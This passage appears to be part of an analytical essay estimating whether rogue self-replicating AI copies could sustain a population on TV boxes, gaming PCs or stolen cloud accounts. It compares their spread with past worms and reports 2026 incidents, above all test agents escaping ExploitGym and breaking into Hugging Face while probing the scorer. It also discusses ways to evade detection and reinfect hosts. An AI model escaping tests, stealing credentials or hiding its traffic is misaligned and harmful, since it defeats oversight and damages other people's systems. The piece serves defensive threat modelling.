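If each copy needs 15 computers to run and keeps each computer for 30 days, the reproduction number R is 2b, where b is the number of computers a copy obtains per day. The population then grows only if each copy obtains more than one computer every two days.

爱范儿 reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated Qwen3.5-9B would need about 28 to 51 hours to set up a model if Qwen3.5-9B itself had to run on television boxes. The next table shows what R would be at that speed if copies set up one box at a time, never failed and always had another box available.

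| Boxes per copy | Time until the first loss | R at 28 hours per box | R at 51 hours per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 26 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 days | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 2 days | 1.7 | 0.94 |

The 15-box copy is close to the threshold of R = 1 even with an endless supply of open boxes. If half of its attempts failed, its R would be between 0.47 and 0.86. If it couldn't replace lost boxes, it would have almost no chance of reproducing. Setting up 15 new boxes at 28 hours each takes 17.5 days, and a copy that loses its first box after two days on average has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of keeping all 15 that long.

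The table may overstate set-up time. Once a copy has worked out how to install the software on one type of box, it can save the procedure and repeat it on the next in much less than a day. Each box needs a piece of the model that is under 0.9 GB at 4 bits, which takes about 12 minutes to send at 10 megabits a second. If set-up is that fast, the acquisition rate would be limited by how quickly the copy finds boxes it can enter, as it probably is for copies on larger machines.

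Whether boxes disappear independently depends on where they are. Fifteen boxes in one building would all go offline if somebody switched off the router. Putting them in fifteen different homes would avoid that, but every token would have to pass through all of them over the internet. If each hand-off took an extra 50 milliseconds, the copy would slow from 0.39 to 0.30 tokens a second, which is tolerable for a copy that is already so slow. The steady traffic between unrelated homes would be more of a problem, because internet providers could learn to recognise it.

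### How many copies could household devices hold?

A rogue AI may have no way to break into most of the world's television boxes, so the size of a real botnet is a better guide to the number of possible hosts than the total number of boxes. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one criminal group's control. Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of television boxes, had more than 2 million devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, 2 million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B.

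According to 爱范儿, those 133,000 copies would together have about as much computing power as 40 H100 data-centre processors. These fit into five ordinary AI servers and rent for about $2,260 a day at the rate used earlier, $2.35 an hour each. Each copy's share is worth less than two cents a day. A copy that wrote 34,000 tokens a day might still earn something from fraud, where a single message can bring in a lot of money, but it could not compete for ordinary work.

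A population on such devices would therefore depend almost entirely on theft, so defenders could stop it by closing enough of the security holes it uses. This may take years, because many off-brand boxes never receive updates and their owners have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, a population would reach 131,000 copies after 17 doublings, or about seven weeks. That growth is slow compared with the Code Red worm, which doubled in minutes, and would give defenders time to react if they noticed it early. But a doubling time applies only if R is above one, and the experiments did not measure how long copies would last on real devices.

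According to 爱范儿, the post's section on defence compares stopping a rogue AI population to controlling an epidemic. Defenders can succeed without eliminating every copy, as long as they push the basic reproduction number below one. The measures listed include Britain's ban on default passwords for connected devices, which shrinks the share of machines a copy could use before any AI escapes, and disconnecting infected customers once an outbreak has begun.

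### Small enough to fit and capable enough to spread

For such a population to be possible, a model has to be small enough to run on the available hosts and capable enough to find, enter and set up new ones. 爱范儿 puts the upper size limit for groups of television boxes at about 30 billion parameters. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, the models that were small enough were not capable enough, and GLM-5.2 was capable enough but too large.

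Saxton's home experiment suggests that the smallest models are far from capable enough. He gave the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 a list of three devices it could control and three rules to follow. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. A model that makes this kind of mistake with three devices is unlikely to get through a long software installation on an unfamiliar computer.

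The larger small models are improving quickly. Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the historical rate continues, and think small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate. It relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Small models have gained about 13.7 points a year on this index. If replication on real devices requires a score 7 points higher than they assumed, the date would be six months later.

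A model's score on a general index is a reasonable but imprecise proxy for its ability to self-replicate. In the Fudan University study, scores on a broad benchmark accounted for only about half of the variation in success at self-replication. GLM-5.2's performance also depended on a fast server and targets without logins. A small model with the same score would have to replicate at the speed of a television box, and on many devices it would first have to break in.

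*Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 4 December 2026) introduced a new generation of Qwen models intended to run on people's own devices. Repeating the eight-machine test with one of these models would test the forecast by showing whether the model can complete the steps that Qwen3.5-9B failed. A more demanding version would run the model on the devices themselves and have each installation make the next one without help from a server.

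The two limits may first meet on computers other than television boxes. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B broke into a third of its targets and copied itself onto them. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Freeman's finding that models of this size fail when they have to combine the steps. The choice of targets may explain the difference, because Palisade used ordinary servers with powerful processors and well-documented software, while Anthropic's targets imitated small Android devices. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6-27B needs about 13.5 GB of memory and fits on a single good gaming card. A copy there would run hundreds of times faster than one spread across 15 television boxes, and it would not fail whenever one of 15 owners unplugged a box.

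Gaming computers also have drawbacks as hosts, because their owners turn them off, notice when games run slowly and usually install updates. A copy on a computer that is on for six hours a day has a quarter as much time to work as a copy on one that is always on, which cuts R to a quarter if nothing else changes. But a single gaming computer can run a model of about 27 billion parameters by itself, so the copy has to find only one vulnerable machine instead of fifteen.

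## How fast real worms, botnets and escaped agents are found and removed

The longer a rogue copy runs on a gaming computer before the owner notices it, the more copies it can start. The laboratory tests did not measure this time because nobody was trying to remove the copies. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, mostly from ordinary worms and human intruders, and since 2026 also from AI agents that escaped their tests.

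### Five worms

On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) in *Code-Red*. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, reached over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Mirai took over cameras, routers and other small devices by trying default passwords, and Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed its growth in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*.

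| Outbreak | Early growth | Size | What held it back | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled every 23 to 37 minutes | 359,000 | A built-in timer, then patching | Restarted in August with under 40 percent of its earlier targets |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Shortage of targets, then blocking of its traffic | Attack traffic surged again in late 2016 |
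| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of machines in about two months | Estimates from 5 to 15 million | Patching, and seizure of the domains it used for instructions | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| Mirai, 2016 | Doubled every 75 minutes | 600,000 at its peak | Rival versions competing for the same devices | Many botnets built from its published code |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 victims in two days | Over 200,000 | A researcher triggered an off switch in its code | Altered versions that ignored the switch |

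To calculate R from a doubling time, we also need the mean lifetime of an infection. If the rates of infection and removal are constant, R is the growth rate multiplied by that lifetime, plus one. If machines stayed infected for a day on average, R was about 14 for Mirai, between 28 and 44 for Code Red and about 7,000 for Slammer. One day is a guess, but R would still be above 2 for all three if the mean lifetime were two hours.

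Owners could not have cleaned machines fast enough to stop such growth. They would have had to clean each one in under 108 minutes on average for Mirai and under 12 seconds for Slammer. The effective R fell mainly because the worms ran out of usable hosts or because every copy stopped at once.

The Conficker worm is the best-documented case of slow removal. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten studied the machines that were still contacting its seized domains six years later, long after the criminals had abandoned it. National centres that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect, and the infections disappeared even more slowly than Windows XP did. The number of infected machines fell from between 5 and 15 million to one million in six years, which implies a mean lifetime of roughly two to four years. Individual infections may have been shorter,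 because a cleaned machine could catch the worm again.

Defenders tolerated this because Conficker could do little without instructions. A rogue AI that makes its own decisions would still be dangerous after somebody seized a domain, because each machine would hold a working copy. Defenders would have to clean each machine.

WannaCry's off switch was a web address that the worm checked before it spread. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address within hours of the outbreak, and copies that could reach it stopped. This removed the original worm, but versions that bypassed the switch kept spreading. They made up nearly all the circulating samples that the security company Sophos examined in 2019, though the part that encrypted victims' files no longer worked.

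### Cleaning household devices

Internet providers can remove infections much faster than Conficker's victims did. In a 2019 study of 220 customers with Mirai infections, 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days when the provider restricted the customer's connection to pages with clean-up instructions. Customers who only received an email did no better than those who weren't notified.

A 92 percent reduction in 14 days corresponds to a removal rate of 18 percent a day, or a mean lifetime of 5.5 days. Some of those infections would have ended anyway, because restarting a device clears Mirai from its memory. An AI stored on the device's disk would survive a restart, so customers would find it harder to remove.

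Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes, has been harder to suppress. XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, counted about 1.8 million active addresses in early December 2025. Unknown parties disabled the botnet's control domains at least three times that month, and the operators responded by publishing their servers' addresses through the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain registrar can delete them. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in January 2026 that after one takedown the botnet had grown from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. Palo Alto Networks' research group analysed a seventh version of the malware in August 2026, according to 林.

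If "almost nothing" means a thousand devices, the botnet doubled about every four and a half hours during that recovery. This speed is weak evidence about R, because Kimwolf's operators recruit devices from central servers instead of having each device recruit the next. They reach many boxes through companies that sell access to household internet connections. The takedowns disconnected the boxes but left that route open, so the operators could recruit the same boxes again. A rogue AI could retake hosts it had been removed from in the same way.

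### Intruders in company networks and stolen accounts

Companies watch their machines more closely than households do. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in its 2024 cases went undetected for a median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion itself and 26 days when an outsider reported it.

R depends on the mean lifetime, not the median. If detection has a constant chance each day, a median of 11 days corresponds to a mean of 16 days and a removal rate of 6.3 percent a day. The true mean is probably longer, since a few intrusions last for months or years. Mandiant also measures only the time until detection, when the intruder may still have access, and no survey can include intrusions that nobody found. However, a copy of an AI might be detected sooner than a human intruder, because it has to keep processors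 running, while many human intruders only need to read files quietly.

Criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, called this "LLMjacking" in 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Somebody will notice a bill that large, but a single copy on two H100s costs only about $113 a day at the contract rate used earlier, and a large company might not notice that until the end of the month, if at all.

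Reliable statistics on how quickly such accounts close are scarce, but the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, described below, provides some dated examples. OpenAI found that its agents had used one stolen storage account from 9 to 13 July, and nobody began to remove the material there until after an alert on 19 July. Hugging Face replaced two stolen credentials within nine days of agents first taking credentials from its servers.

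Some stolen access also expires without anyone noticing the theft. At Hugging Face the agents obtained access tokens that lasted 24 hours, while OpenAI's own software repository had issued them tokens valid for a year, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Short expiry times limit how long a copy that depends on one token can last, but they helped less here because the agents also stole the key for issuing new tokens.

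### From OpenAI's test into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, which asks agents to exploit software flaws. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

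OpenAI's technical report gives most of the times below, in UTC. The time the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
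| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents control the software repository, and takes it offline |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt repository online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action at Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI |
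| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test runs |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion 46 hours after the first command on one of its servers. The campaign lasted 4.5 days, counting from the agents' first recorded action on another company's system on 9 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs 11.7 days after agents regained internet access, but only 5.5 hours after the alert on 19 July.

OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' behaviour three times before that alert, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed. The removal rate is therefore the rate at which people notice a problem multiplied by the chance that they shut it down. Better monitoring would have raised only the rate of noticing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR's David Rein had estimated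 a few days to at most weeks for Anthropic, and the 11.7 days fall within that range.

Hugging Face had a similar problem. Several of its security tools produced signals, but nobody connected them or rated them as urgent during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. 11 July was also a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

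Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and on 11 cluster nodes they set up workloads that restarted themselves. According to trackr.live, deleting individual workloads would not have stopped these. According to an industry post-mortem co-author writing for SANS, a security training institute, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its staff could not tell leftover test code from genuine malware.

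OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version running on 29 July, even though it owned the computers the models ran on. A hidden copy on somebody else's computer would presumably be easier to miss.

### Did anything reproduce?

Bruce Schneier asked how the case differed from the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. The difference that matters for R is that the Morris worm copied itself and OpenAI's agents did not. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The self-restarting workloads on the 11 nodes carried out the agents' instructions but contained no model, so they would have been useless without the agents.

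Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched all of the agents, and many stopped early on 12 July when their runs ended. Crawley and Tanaka count recruiting an already running agent as an addition to a population, and cite this incident as an example. By their definition the rogue population grew, even though agents started no full copies.

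That zero is weak evidence about what the agents could have done, because their task didn't require them to make another copy. They had administrator access to computer clusters at a company whose main business is distributing AI models. An agent trying to install an open-weight model would already have done much of the work, but it would still have needed a suitable processor that nobody else was using.

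### The other incidents

The OpenAI case led Anthropic to review its own transcripts, starting on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. PBS reported that neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

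These delays of three and seven months are much longer than those at OpenAI or Hugging Face. No agent was at large for that long, because each stopped when its test ended. The delays show that a victim can completely overlook a short break-in. A copy that stayed on the machine would have given the victim more chances to notice it.

In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, according to Fortune (2026). Those systems ran the package, not Claude itself, so this was not reproduction either. But it suggests that an AI could reach several machines with a single action, which would make its acquisition rate high but uneven. At least one of the 15 was a security company's malware scanner, and a package that reaches scanners may not last long. In another case, a research model scanned about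 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped once it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise.

The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access (discussed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. These cases make break-ins by AI agents look less exceptional, but estimating a removal rate requires dated records of entry and shutdown.

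### Turning times into removal rates

For each observed time, the table gives the acquisition rate at which R would equal one if that time were the mean lifetime of a rogue copy. The last column gives the longest time a copy could spend looking for each usable target, calculated as before from Palisade's results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Observation | Lifetime | New hosts per day for R = 1 | Longest search |
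|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, first command to last action | 1.9 days | 0.52 | 15 hours |
| The whole campaign outside OpenAI | 4.5 days | 0.22 | 1.5 days |
| Mirai with restricted connections | 5.5 days | 0.18 | 1.8 days |
| OpenAI, internet access to first shutdowns | 11.7 days | 0.085 | 3.9 days |
| Company intrusions, from Mandiant's median | 16 days | 0.063 | 5.3 days |
| Oldest of Anthropic's first three cases | About 3 months | 0.011 | 30 days |
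| Conficker | 2 to 4 years | About 0.001 | 9 to 15 months |

The required acquisition rate varies by a factor of several hundred, so the choice of host matters more than any plausible difference in how well models copy themselves. On neglected machines like those Conficker infected, a copy could replace itself by finding one usable target in nine months. But most such machines are too weak to run a capable model, and a well-guarded data centre is closer to the top of the table.

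The Toronto worm's first-day rate of about 1.2 new hosts per copy would give an R above one in every row, but the worm was spreading on a network of deliberately weakened machines.

The rows from single incidents are very imprecise. If the chance of removal is constant, one observed lifetime of 1.9 days is compatible with a true mean anywhere from half a day to 76 days. Hugging Face removed all the agents' footholds at about the same time, so its 41 servers count as one observation, not 41.

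### Easier to notice

Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single network packet. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model is about 300 million times as large. Sending it takes 16 minutes even over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so no population of such copies could double in seconds. Running the model also takes a lot of power. A gaming card that draws 350 watts around the clock uses 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, more than a quarter of what an average American household uses.

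A program that uses a computer heavily is not always removed quickly. Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which hackers secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent for AIs that would take computing power to run more agents. Mining software also keeps processors busy and raises electricity bills, yet cryptojacking has persisted for years. The software can slow down when the owner is using the computer, and an AI could do the same, though it would get less done.

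OpenAI's agents were also conspicuous because they took so many actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 of them, an average of 2.7 a minute for four and a half days, and Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. Suppose each action has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm that people act on. Then an intruder that takes 17,613 actions has an 83 percent chance of being caught, and one that takes 1,000 actions has about a 10 percent chance. An AI that needed fewer attempts would therefore have both faster acquisition and slower removal.

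The agents also made their activity hard to interpret by exchanging commands through ordinary public websites and encoding their data. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The logs contained all the traffic, but people could not necessarily interpret it in time.

### Harder to stop

A patch permanently reduced the number of machines that Code Red could infect, because the worm exploited only one flaw. OpenAI's agents, however, reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw 47 hours after the company had rebuilt its repository and blocked the paths they had used before.

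If patching stops all acquisition, the population shrinks only until the AI finds a new route. If that takes two days, 84 percent of copies would survive at a mean lifetime of 11.7 days, and 35 percent at 1.9 days. Either share would be enough for a large population to recover. Patching is more effective when defenders also remove copies quickly, because fewer copies are left to use the next flaw.

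The 47 hours may be unusually short, because OpenAI kept launching new agents with the same task into the same environment, and the research model had trained during the months when the earlier message board and internet access existed. A small population on the open internet would have less computing power to search for flaws, and each flaw it found might work on only a few of its targets.

Material left from one intrusion can help the next. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository's storage, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. Defenders who delete every copy but leave such material behind reduce the population without reducing R very much.

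### Defenders with AI

Hugging Face's language models for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion. Its AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company estimates took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A rogue copy of an open-weight model would face no such refusals, and defenders who have not prepared an alternative lose time.

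Monitoring by the developer's own AI systems could also catch agents earlier. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have cut the time to detection from over eleven days to about three or less. The system would not help with a copy running outside the company, where OpenAI cannot read the copy's reasoning.

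After the incident, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommended an emergency shutdown that works independently of the AI system, detection that connects activity across machines, and rehearsed recovery from clean images. These measures directly address the delays at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but they are less useful on household devices, whose owners have no security team.

The post-mortem also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and servers, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones (SANS). Decoys could limit R however fast an AI works. Suppose a share d of the targets that look usable are decoys, an attempt on a real target succeeds with probability p, and touching a decoy always leads to the removal of the copy that did it. A copy then makes (1 − d)/d attempts on real targets, on average, before it hits a decoy, so the part of R that comes from theft cannot exceed

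p × (1 − d)/d

With p at one third, this limit is 3 if a tenth of the targets are decoys and 1 if a quarter are. Working faster doesn't raise the limit, because the copy also reaches the decoys sooner. The last assumption is the difficult one, because a decoy reveals the address of the attacking machine, which may belong to a household or a company in another country, and somebody still has to persuade the owner to switch it off.
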